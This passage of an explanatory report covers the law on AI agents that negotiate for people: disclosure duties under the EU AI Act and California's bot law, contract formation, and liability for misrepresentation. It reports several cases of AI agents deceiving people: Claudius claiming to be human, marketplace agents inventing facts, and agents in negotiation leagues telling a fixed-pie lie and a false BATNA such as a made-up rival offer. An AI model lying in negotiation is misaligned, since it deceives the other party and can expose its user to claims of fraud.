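CarEdge, a specialised American service, goes further by selling automated negotiation with car dealers. For *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, Kern (2026) interviewed its chief executive, Zach Shefska, about whether dealers should be free to turn such agents away. Kern points out that a dealer controls which prices it discloses, how it communicates and what conditions it attaches to an offer. Shefska has a stake in the question because his business depends on dealers answering its agents. In China, buyers may instead negotiate with a seller's agent. Liang and Xu mention FishBargain, which bargains for individual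 sellers on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

AI companies are still working out how such agents should behave. Colliander relays a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while still allowing the other side a reasonable outcome. Anthropic's intended uses include haggling over goods, customer service disputes and salary offers. One idea was to have the user sign a document, like a power of attorney, setting out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic is also considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. It declined to comment on the report.

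### When an agent has to identify itself

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Under the Act, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. People must be informed by the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person that they are dealing with an AI. The duty covers only the fact that the agent is an AI, so an agent can comply and still conceal its limits and preferences.

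California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication and so encourage a sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law. The law defines "online" as appearing on a public-facing website or application, so it may not cover an agent that bargains by private email.

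For a day or so in 2025, Anthropic's agent Claudius claimed to be a person and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods. Anthropic had not set out to mislead anyone, and its employees knew Claudius was an AI. A company that intended to deceive customers, for example by giving an agent a human name and telling it to deny being an AI in order to sell cars, would be in a much weaker position under either law.

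Disclosing that an agent is an AI can get its user a worse deal, since people offered less to counterparts labelled AI in two of the experiments described earlier. An operator therefore has a commercial reason not to disclose it where the law allows.

### What the law says about an agent that lies

Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, under which an automated agent and a person can form a contract. Anthropic therefore overstated the gap on this basic question when it wrote, after its marketplace experiment, that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Harder questions remain about what happens when an agent goes beyond what its user authorised, and whether the user can approve the deal afterwards. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* lists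 both issues, authority and ratification, among those that lawyers still have to settle.

Ordinary rules on misrepresentation apply whether a person or a program delivered the false statement. In American contract law, someone can generally cancel a contract if a fraudulent or material misstatement persuaded them to agree and they were justified in relying on it. A material misstatement is one likely to affect a reasonable person's decision. An agent in the office marketplace falsely claimed to have been busy moving into a new flat, but that statement was probably not material.

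Courts might treat the leagues' two best-documented lies differently under these rules. The fixed-pie lie misstates what a party wants, which courts may see as ordinary bargaining talk. Pilot's false BATNA is riskier if it is an invented rival offer, because that is a factual claim. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had allegedly made up another offer to get a higher rent.

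An operator is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot when buying tickets. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case concerned a careless mistake, not a bargaining tactic, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

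Fraud is harder to prove, because it usually requires that someone knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. A designer who writes a lie into a script, as Nazari did for LyingAgent, clearly knows it is false. A user who only tells a language model to get the best price may not expect it to invent a rival buyer. Without proving fraud, the other party could still try to cancel the contract over a material misstatement, but would first have to discover that it was false.
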